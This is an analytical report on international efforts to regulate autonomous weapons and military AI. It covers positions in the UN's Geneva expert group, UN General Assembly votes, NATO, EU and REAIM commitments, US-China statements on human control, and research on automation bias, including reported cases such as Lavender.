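China fits into none of these groups. It says it would ban some autonomous weapons, but it has defined them so narrowly that few armed forces would want one. In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, China gave "unacceptable" autonomous weapons five characteristics. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target, and learns from its surroundings, expanding its own abilities beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would not cover a loitering munition that searches for a missile launcher, because it attacks only what matches its profile and does not teach itself new functions. IHL already prohibits weapons that strike without distinction, so a ban this narrow would add little to it.

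China's statements in September 2026 also combined strong principles with loose restrictions. China argued that human control should be the core of the text and, like many supporters of a treaty, preferred the old phrase "human judgement and control". But according to the United Nations transcript, it asked to remove the limits on scale, duration and area and keep only the limit on types of target. It objected to a rule against changing a weapon's parameters after activation, and wanted developers to build in the means of deactivation only "as needed". At the preparatory meeting it asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" and did not say whether that should lead to a treaty.

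Ukraine is fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones, and it abstained in the General Assembly's 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). In the final GGE session, however, it differed from the resisting group by defending much of the text against cuts. It opposed deleting whole paragraphs and wanted to keep the criteria for control because some states could exploit their absence. It also supported testing the weapons in simulations that reproduce the real circumstances of use, and called their reliability and predictability a matter of common sense, since any responsible user would want both.

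According to another United Nations transcript, Ukraine also asked for "must" instead of "should" in the paragraphs on reducing bias, and denied that investigating violations is purely a state's internal affair. But it also asked to add military necessity to the list of legal principles. These positions don't commit Ukraine to a treaty, but they show that a country can need autonomous weapons urgently and still want detailed rules for them, perhaps all the more when it accuses its enemy of breaking the existing ones.

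### What the votes and counts measure

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes first. The 2023 figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, the 2024 figures from Human Rights Watch, and the 2025 figures from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

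| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the GGE's elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations in the CCW on an instrument |

After the committee's vote, the full Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

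Support has hardly changed even though the requests have become more demanding, but the opposition has changed more. India voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second, and was not among the opponents in 2026. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024 and voted against in 2026. The most important change is the United States' vote against the 2026 text, since it neither opposed nor abstained in the first two years. The totals cannot show how much of that change came from the stronger request and how much from a new administration in Washington.

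Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes for negotiating an "instrument", which can be voluntary. Fewer states support binding law. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 halfway through the Review Conference in November, so at least 65 of the states that voted for negotiations were not among them. Reuters reported a similar figure at the end of the conference, with around 100 countries backing the move towards regulation and the United States, Russia and Israel opposing binding measures, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

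Two other counts come from Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project. It lists 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument at any time since its monitoring began. Because that total is cumulative and includes states that are not parties to the CCW, the difference between 130 and 98 does not mean that 32 governments changed their minds. The project also found 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, some of which have never explicitly asked for a treaty. The 76 states expressed that support for versions of the text that predate the final week's cuts.

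Of those 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW, more than half of its members. If all 70 wanted a conference under Article 8, they would have the majority needed to convene it, but in the convention's ordinary meetings a majority is not enough to make a decision. In Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the Associated Press attributed the weaker outcome in November to opposition from a single country, Russia.

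The counts also give equal weight to states that manufacture autonomous weapons and states that have none. Opponents of a binding instrument are a small minority of the world's governments, but they made up 8 of the 26 countries that spoke most in the GGE session of March 2026. Of the other 18, 13 supported a binding instrument and 5 had not declared a position.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia and Israel argue that IHL already covers autonomous weapons, so no new law is needed. Supporters of a treaty agree that IHL covers these weapons but reply that its rules are too general to guide an engineer or a commander on a particular weapon. A duty to take precautions does not specify, for example, how long a munition may search a road on its own. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the September report mostly recalls general principles, without giving developers and users the operational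 guidance they need. Norway said that states had yet to work out "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie". Sri Lanka argued in the GGE that the existing framework was not designed for algorithmic warfare and that specific, binding rules should complement it.

The GGE's debate is good evidence that states read the same law differently. The United States said that IHL always requires three measures when a force attacks with an autonomous weapon: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Denmark found no explicit rule on human control in IHL but thought that lawful use of such a weapon always requires some human involvement. Israel denied that the law requires a human determination for each specific use, according to the United Nations transcript. Military lawyers in one country could therefore approve a use of a weapon that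 lawyers in another would reject, which is the problem Austria wants a treaty to solve.

It is less certain that a treaty would solve the problem. The same governments would have to agree on the wording, and they could choose phrases that each interprets differently, as they did with "control and human judgement". Brazil complained that the September report did not recognise a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, although Brazil regards that ban as existing law. Joining a treaty also evidently does not guarantee that a state will comply with it. Ukraine pointed out that some countries outside Additional Protocol I have effective procedures for reviewing weapons, while some countries inside it have none.

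The United States proposes instead to clarify the existing rules and compare how armed forces apply them. This could reduce the disagreement about law without a protocol. It would do less to reduce the disagreement about interests, because a government can depart from a guideline more easily than from a treaty. Some states guard that freedom carefully. Türkiye, for example, stated in its reservations that accepting the word "must" did not mean that the rules in question were settled customary law, which would bind it whether or not it had joined a treaty.

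### Does the law require control during the attack?

Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout an operation. Singapore objected that an air-defence system leaves only seconds to intervene. Finland shared the concern, saying that every weapon has a point of no return after which nobody can call off the attack.

The ICRC's answer is control of effects in each specific attack, which it derives from the existing duty to anticipate, direct and limit what a weapon does. Norway answered Singapore more directly, reading the Irish phrase to mean that when the law requires a person to make a judgement, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. Norway cited the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which can require a new assessment when circumstances change.

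Norway's reading answers much of the air-defence objection, because the control it requires applies more to the time a system is on alert than to the seconds when it fires. Suppose a battery stands in automatic mode for three hours and fires twice, for a few seconds each time. The law cannot require an officer to weigh each interception in those seconds. But if an airliner is about to enter the area in the second hour, the officer has to reconsider the use of automatic mode and must be able to turn it off.

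Israel's reservation goes further than Singapore's. The chair had proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of the attack that it would comply with the law. Israel feared this condition would require a human determination each time and thought it contradicted the idea of indirect control. It wanted the text to specify the lawful result and leave out the decision process. Türkiye's reservation about constant control is closer to Singapore's.

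Bangladesh had the opposite worry, that the word "indirectly" would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". Nigeria asked the group to rule out control that exists only in name, and Sri Lanka called "indirectly" a legal loophole that could reduce control to programming before the mission. Sri Lanka argued that weighing proportionality and recognising surrender require human reasoning in a changing battle, which nobody can supply in advance.

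Pakistan identified a more precise problem in the words "provided they determine". A commander who decided in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful would meet the condition, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act, and a careful commander may lack the capacity to stop the munition.

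Most of this disagreement is about the law, and it is narrower than it sounds. Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC all accept that the law does not require constant direct control, and the United States accepts that it sometimes requires intervention. The American delegation proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". That phrase does not settle who decides what is feasible, or whether a force may choose a weapon without a radio link and then argue that intervention was not feasible. An army that expects the enemy to jam its signals has an interest in a permissive interpretation.

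Finland also claimed that software on board an autonomous weapon can abort an attack at any point, even after people have lost the ability to do so. If that software reliably recognised a bus beside a missile launcher, it could protect the passengers better than an operator whose link had failed. Tests could measure how often it does this, but they could not settle whether the law allows a machine's check to replace a person's duty to cancel the attack.

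### Should weapons that target people be banned?

The September report did not include the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC told the preparatory meeting that negotiators should settle the issue.

The first argument for the ban is that a machine may fail to recognise soldiers who have surrendered or are badly wounded. The only sign may be a gesture or a dropped rifle, whereas a tank remains a military object whatever its crew intends. How often machines would make this error is a question of fact, and the answer may change as sensors and software improve.

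The second argument is that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. The UN and the Red Cross had something like this in mind in August 2026 when they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). This disagreement is moral, so it does not fit neatly under fact, law or interest.

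Some governments try to give the moral argument legal force through the Martens Clause. This provision of the laws of war places people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover. Armenia wanted the GGE's text to refer to the clause, and Pakistan said that autonomous weapons raise questions under it that the targeting rules do not fully settle. The United Arab Emirates was open to mentioning ethics but insisted that ethical considerations must not create additional legal commitments. Ireland later regretted that the report no longer mentioned the role of ethical perspectives.

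Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people can argue that enemy soldiers are lawful targets. IHL forbids attacks on protected people, and weapons that cannot avoid them or that cause unnecessary suffering, but it does not usually forbid a weapon just because it is aimed at people. Israel considers current IHL sufficient for any autonomous weapon, and Russia rejects all preventive prohibitions, so neither position allows for this ban. A critic could add that the ICRC's position is inconsistent, since it would allow a machine to destroy a tank with three people inside but not to shoot one armed soldier beside it. The ICRC's concern about error partly explains the difference, and does so better than the moral argument, because a machine can recognise a tank more easily than it can judge a person's intentions.

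The ban would also restrict some armed forces much more than others. A navy that uses autonomous weapons against missiles and ships would lose little, while an army that is short of soldiers and faces infantry along a wide front might lose a weapon it badly wants. A compromise might allow these weapons only in places without civilians, but that would not protect soldiers who are trying to surrender.

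### Would limits bind only those who comply?

Singapore accepts that many countries regard a legally binding instrument as the gold standard. But it told the preparatory meeting that a premature treaty would fall short of that standard, because it would hardly be effective without the states that can develop and operate these weapons. South Korea also wanted all the major states in the process. The fear is that a treaty without them would restrain only governments already inclined to be careful.

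The fear that an enemy will secretly break a limit is stronger for autonomous weapons than for many others. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may differ from one that does not only in a software setting, and the wreckage may not show which setting was in use. A state that complies with a limit could therefore have trouble finding out whether its enemy does.

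The Philippines replied that autonomous weapons concern everyone, so the great military powers should not dominate the discussion. A treaty can have some effect without those powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, but most other countries did, and the legal trade in the mines almost stopped. Sceptics can point out that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left that treaty because of the threat from Russia. All four had abstained from the General Assembly's 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. Governments that expect an invasion seem to judge limits on weapons by what the likely invader will do.

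Russia makes a different case against limits. It told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can significantly reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. The United States had described how they could do this in a 2018 working paper for the GGE. For example, a machine does not have to fire quickly to protect itself, so it can wait until it has identified a target with more certainty. A munition can also destroy or disarm itself if it finds nothing to attack.

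These effects are plausible, but some of them do not depend on autonomy. An unmanned aircraft with good sensors can send its picture to an officer who is also out of danger and able to wait. A fair test would compare an autonomous weapon with a person who has the same sensors, rather than with a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. Self-destruct mechanisms do not depend on autonomy either, since a guided missile under human control can have one.

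Autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians in each attack but more overall if a government starts more wars, or makes many more attacks, because it risks fewer of its own soldiers. In the 2025 resolution, states expressed concern that these weapons might lower the threshold for conflict and contribute to escalation, according to Stop Killer Robots. Evidence on whether the weapons protect civilians would have to cover how often armed forces use them as well as how accurately they strike.

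Both sides would need records to settle whether a weapon spared civilians whom a human operator would have killed. Without records of how the weapon's AI reached its output, nobody outside the armed force that used it can check. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain told the GGE that "traceable" is a technical term for the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output. Britain preferred to use only "explainability", which it considered clearer. Brazil, Ireland and Norway later regretted that the report had lost its references to traceability.

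## What have alliances and groups of states promised outside the treaty talks?

Governments have made promises about military AI outside the CCW, and most cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Governments usually accepted softer wording in exchange for this wider scope, and almost none of the promises are legally binding. NATO policy has included traceability, which Brazil, Ireland and Norway found missing from the Geneva report, since 2021.

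### NATO's principles

NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, set out six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to every type of AI application, including software that ranks targets. Two of them concern human control. Under responsibility and accountability, allies will develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". Under governability, AI applications will allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for steps such as switching a system off when it behaves in unintended ways.

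The published summary never uses the phrase "human control" and doesn't define "appropriate", so an ally could argue that an officer who approves the strike on the warehouse after ten seconds has met the standard. The provision on switching systems off doesn't clearly require that anyone be able to stop a loitering munition that dives at a missile launcher while a bus stands beside it, because the munition is behaving as its makers intended. The lawfulness principle might require this, but it refers back to the same humanitarian law that governments already interpret differently.

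A 2022 NATO plan applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI. In it, NATO also promises to align with guiding principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019, one of which is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

NATO's 2024 revision of the strategy kept the six principles and planned assessment templates, review processes and a network of test centres to put them into effect. It also put more emphasis on speed, calling it vital to use technologies such as generative AI "as soon as possible" where applicable. Allies can verify their own systems, because the principles allow checks at national level. The alliance has a Data and AI Review Board, but NATO (2022) describes it as a forum for allies.

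In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, allied leaders said they were "adopting powerful AI models" but mentioned neither the principles nor human control. The declaration has only six short paragraphs, so the omission proves little on its own. But ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian research centre, argues that competition with China has led the United States, the alliance's largest member, to cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. It cites a presidential memorandum calling for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI, and a new Pentagon strategy that puts speed first.

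European armies buy many of their weapons from American companies. ICDS points out that these armies had assumed the weapons would continue to comply with the shared principles. A buyer can test a targeting system, but may not be able to inspect the model inside it or the data its makers used.

### The European Union

The European Union has used stronger words than NATO but has less power over armed forces. In 2018 the European Parliament called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. But the EU's treaties leave national security to member states, so the Parliament cannot tell an army how to choose its targets.

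The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI, follows that division. Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to the preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on use, so if an army lends its software to the police, the Act applies to police use of it.

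Because of the exclusion, the Act's rules on human oversight, including a second check on some identifications, do not apply to military targeting software. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk civilian systems must design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. When software identifies a person remotely from a face or another physical feature, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, although governments may waive this for police and border forces.

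The European Defence Fund makes human control a condition of funding, which gives the requirement more force. The fund has about €8 billion for joint military research and development between 2021 and 2027. Its regulation denies support for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. The European Commission screens proposals for ethical problems and can refuse a grant.

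The condition does not cover weapons that attack only radars. Because of the word "possibility", it also seems to allow a drone with two modes, one that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not. Under the Geneva characterization, the same drone is an autonomous weapon because it can operate without that approval. A government can still pay for an excluded weapon from its own budget.

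### The American declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Endorsing states agree that they should use military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Personnel should exercise "appropriate care", and senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences. States should also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of the declaration resembles NATO's principles, and both borrow from principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

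The first version also asked states to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. The revised version dropped that clause.

By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India had not. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about how they apply it, but each state decides for itself what information is appropriate, with no outside check.

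The declaration's status is unclear. It has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, so a government can stop acting on it without withdrawing. The second Trump administration inherited the initiative, and in February 2026 it declined to endorse a text from another process that makes many of the same points.

### The REAIM summits

That process is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in The Hague in 2023. Companies, academics and campaigners attend as well as governments. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted more than 50 states that backed the Call to Action from The Hague and more than 60 that backed the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024. Fewer backed the Pathways to Action from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, where 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at the time, according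 to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The number had reached 40 when RSIS counted, and REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45.

The United States endorsed the first two texts but not the third. China endorsed only the first, although a Reuters report in Dawn doesn't list it as an endorser of either earlier text. Russia, India and Israel are also missing from the A Coruña list. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign.

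Of NATO's 32 members, 24 have endorsed this text. The United States has not, and neither have Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which have also left the landmine treaty. Their reasons may be different here, but they stayed out even though a voluntary text commits them to much less than a treaty would. Finland also left the landmine treaty but endorsed this text. Türkiye endorsed it too, although it opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

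The promises on human control changed from one REAIM summit to the next. The Hague text stressed human oversight and acknowledged that people have limited time and capacity. The Seoul text called for measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force", and for human control over nuclear decisions. The A Coruña text contained neither commitment. It said instead that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", with a degree of human involvement that suits the context, the system and human factors such as training and fatigue.

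This is a retreat on the use of force, because it drops the word "control". It goes further on decision-support software, which the Geneva report barely addresses. Mentioning fatigue is also sensible, because the officer who approves a strike on the warehouse may have approved forty others that night.

The A Coruña text asks governments to keep audit trails, report incidents and make sure that states and individuals, rather than machines, remain accountable. It takes note that REAIM's expert commission called for robust oversight, but creates no body to provide it. Governments would share information about their policies voluntarily and "where consistent with national security".

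### Nuclear weapons and the Lima statement

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published these points. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, repeated them in October 2026, which suggests that China has not disowned them since the change of president in Washington.

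The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul text, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier, covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. Suppose early-warning software reports a missile launch that has not happened, and a president has a few minutes to respond. A person would still make the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but would base it on a machine's mistake. The warehouse example involves the same problem, but the consequences here would be far worse.

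Neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems, so neither can verify the promise. Russia did not take part in it.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents among the outcomes. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. These arrangements could help the two governments deal with an accident, but they do not limit what AI may decide.

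The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". All three statements appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

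China's account is different. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control. They attributed this to Xi alone and did not mention military AI. At the White House in September, Xi had already called for AI to stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The phrase could equally refer to weapons or to civilian AI systems that escape their makers' control.

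In AsiaOne's quotes, Bessent cited no document recording the agreement, and China's account does not mention it. Unless the two governments publish a text, outsiders have no agreed wording to interpret and no list of the weapons or decisions it covers. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

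China's silence doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. Governments choose what to include in their accounts of such meetings, and the leaders may well have agreed on the point in conversation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could give them a chance to put the commitment in writing. Until they do, either government can deny or redefine it.

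### What counts as a "major" military action?

Bessent's three statements differ greatly in scope. "Any military decisions" would include choosing a fuel convoy's route. "Major military actions" covers much less, and the statement about launching a "major military operation" may cover only orders that presidents and senior commanders already give in person.

If the agreement is limited by the word "major", it implies that AI may act alone in smaller actions, which would presumably include one munition's attack on one missile launcher. IHL has no such threshold. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack on a single lorry as they do to an invasion.

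The size of an action is also a poor guide to its risk of escalation. CCTV retold a September 2026 CNN report about an American patrol on the high seas. The patrol prepared to board a merchant ship after intelligence produced with an AI chatbot wrongly indicated that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence at the last moment and found the mistake. Boarding one ship is a small operation, but if the ship had been Chinese, the mistake could have started a serious crisis.

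The words "launched" and "involved" weaken the promise further. If a president orders a bombing campaign, a human was involved in launching it, even if software then selects every target. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 would satisfy this wording however its officers approved individual strikes. A person can also be "involved" without the time, information or authority to refuse.

Bessent was speaking on television, where people choose their words less carefully than in a treaty, so "major" may have been shorthand. A written version could drop the word or define it by a strike's likely consequences rather than its size.

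### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Scope | Wording on control | Members | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021) | All defence AI | Weak: "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | 32 allies | By NATO or each ally |
| EU defence fund (2021) | EU-funded development of lethal autonomous weapons | Strong but narrow: possibility of "meaningful human control" in strikes on humans | 27 EU states | Commission can refuse money |
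| Political Declaration (2023) | All military AI | Weak: "appropriate care" | 58 states in late 2024 | None from outside |
| Lima statement (2024) | Decision to use nuclear weapons | Strong: "human control" | United States, China | None |
| A Coruña text (2026) | All military AI | Moderate: AI should "support, not replace" judgement | 45 states | None from outside |
| Shenzhen talks (2026) | "Any" decisions, or only "major" actions | Weak: humans "involved" | United States and China, according to Bessent | None |

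Governments have accepted the strong wording, "human control", only in two narrow cases: nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945, and one category of weapon that they want to build with EU money. They have promised only care and judgement for the software their officers use every day.

### Have the pledges changed anything?

These promises have had some effect on budgets and institutions. The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in defence start-ups, reprints the alliance's six principles in its responsible investment strategy (NIF, 2026). The Netherlands and South Korea, the first two REAIM hosts, took military AI to the UN General Assembly, which has since passed two resolutions on it. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister now at the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel between China and the United States for AI incidents had begun to operate.

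Changes in how armed forces choose targets are much harder to find. The United States is the best case to examine, because it had issued its own declaration and accepted NATO's principles and the first two REAIM texts. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to turn the American military into an "AI-first" force. According to media reports cited by CSET, the Maven Smart System, the American targeting platform, was key to the pace of that year's campaign against Iran. Neither suggests that the pledges made targeting slower or more careful.

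A fast campaign does not prove that the United States broke a pledge either. Its officers may have checked every target with what their commanders considered appropriate care, and no text defines "appropriate" more precisely. The officer who stopped the boarding of the merchant ship did what all these documents call for, but CCTV's account does not connect that decision to any of them, and a careful officer might have done the same in 2015.

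The effect of the Lima statement is also hard to judge. Both countries probably kept people in charge of nuclear decisions before 2024, so it may have confirmed a practice rather than changed one. Its value would be in discouraging a future government from automating those decisions, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about a plan that officials dropped.

Governments that endorse such texts may be the ones that would have been careful anyway. To measure a pledge's effect, a researcher would need figures from before and after it, such as how long officers take to approve a target and how many proposals they reject. Armed forces rarely publish these figures. The audit trails and incident reports that the A Coruña text recommends could supply them, but the text sets no date for reporting back, and RSIS doubts that there will be a fourth summit.

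## Does a person who approves each target control the decision?

A person who approves each target can control the decision, but only under conditions that an armed force may neglect when it wants to attack quickly. Approval satisfies the wording of most pledges on military AI, but it protects nobody if the person would have approved anything the software proposed. Researchers have measured how people respond to advice from a machine, and several wars have shown what can happen when people trust bad advice or ignore good advice.

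### What the experiments found

Automation bias has an opposite, *algorithm aversion*, which leads people to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments on a military task. In 2022, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, participants had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

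Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25 per cent, for people with a middling background in AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

However, switching is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. People with scores that low have good reason to take advice, so the study is better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who is wrong to do so.

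In a newer experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the answer.

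| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row measures automation bias better than the second, which includes trials with correct advice that could not mislead anyone. Wrong advice misled cadets about one time in twelve and civilians more than one time in six. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the civilians.

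Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. People probably distrusted the machine less than the row suggests. The cadets' 516 trials are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which 236 cadets would have received AI advice, so the trials seem to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

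The results suggest that officers may resist bad advice better than civilians do, but they don't show that military training is the reason. They are also limited evidence about combat, because the cadets were student volunteers who spent about twelve minutes on a survey, with no commander waiting and no lives at stake. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas an army would presumably field a system that is usually right, and people miss more errors when a machine is consistently accurate, according to a review that Kahn and colleagues quote.

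Participants also, unusually, made their own decisions before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a target list sees the machine's answer first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which did not use military tasks, people who could see a model's suggestions on hard questions adopted a correct suggestion 77 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 61 per cent of the time. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the cadets, but the rate for incorrect suggestions is a reason for caution about any screen that opens with a recommendation.

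Two simulations from 2024 more closely resembled a decision to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a robot gave people random feedback after they had identified someone as an enemy or a civilian ally, and their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. They were less willing to reverse their choice when they had identified a civilian ally, so people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold fire.

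Professional experience probably helps too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise.

### Too much trust, and too little

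During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn, whose sources include a 2004 British Ministry of Defence document, describe failures in the software that tracked aircraft and the equipment that distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An error in an automated aid started the sequence of events, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped it continue. The machine's contribution is better established here than in any of the later cases, although Patriot's automation was far simpler than today's AI.

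The crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. They had complete authority over the decision, and their use of it made the outcome worse.

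### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a system that Israel's military has reportedly used to identify people in Gaza for assassination (Fortune, 2024). Another system, the Gospel, lists buildings and other structures, according to Common Dreams.

The main claims about Lavender come from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people as potential targets, according to researchers at Utrecht University. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the person was male, even though the army knew the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

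An officer who checked only the target's sex could notice that the software had listed a woman by mistake, but not that a man had only a loose connection to an armed group, which is one of the errors the investigation described. The officer could therefore carry out the check perfectly and still approve most of the wrong targets. More time would not have helped much unless the officer also had to check something else about the target.

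According to The Conversation, the Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be accurate, since the military was stating a rule and the officers were describing what happened in practice. An Israeli intelligence source had told another outlet that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all".

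Kahn and colleagues doubt the 20-second account. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they think Lavender's use more likely reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote and offer no new evidence for it. If they are right, the most important human decision was the choice of that level, which applied to a great many people at once. The officer who looked at each name would have had much less control than whoever set the level.

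No official finding has established how many deaths resulted from Lavender's errors. Commanders had also loosened the rules about whom they could kill. The army had previously reserved assassination for senior Hamas operatives whom it had thoroughly assessed, so the looser rules would have produced more deaths even if the software had made no mistakes. There is even less evidence about the Gospel. The main claim is that it could produce dozens of targets a day, which shows that reviewers were under pressure but not how often they were wrong.

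### Maven and the school in Minab

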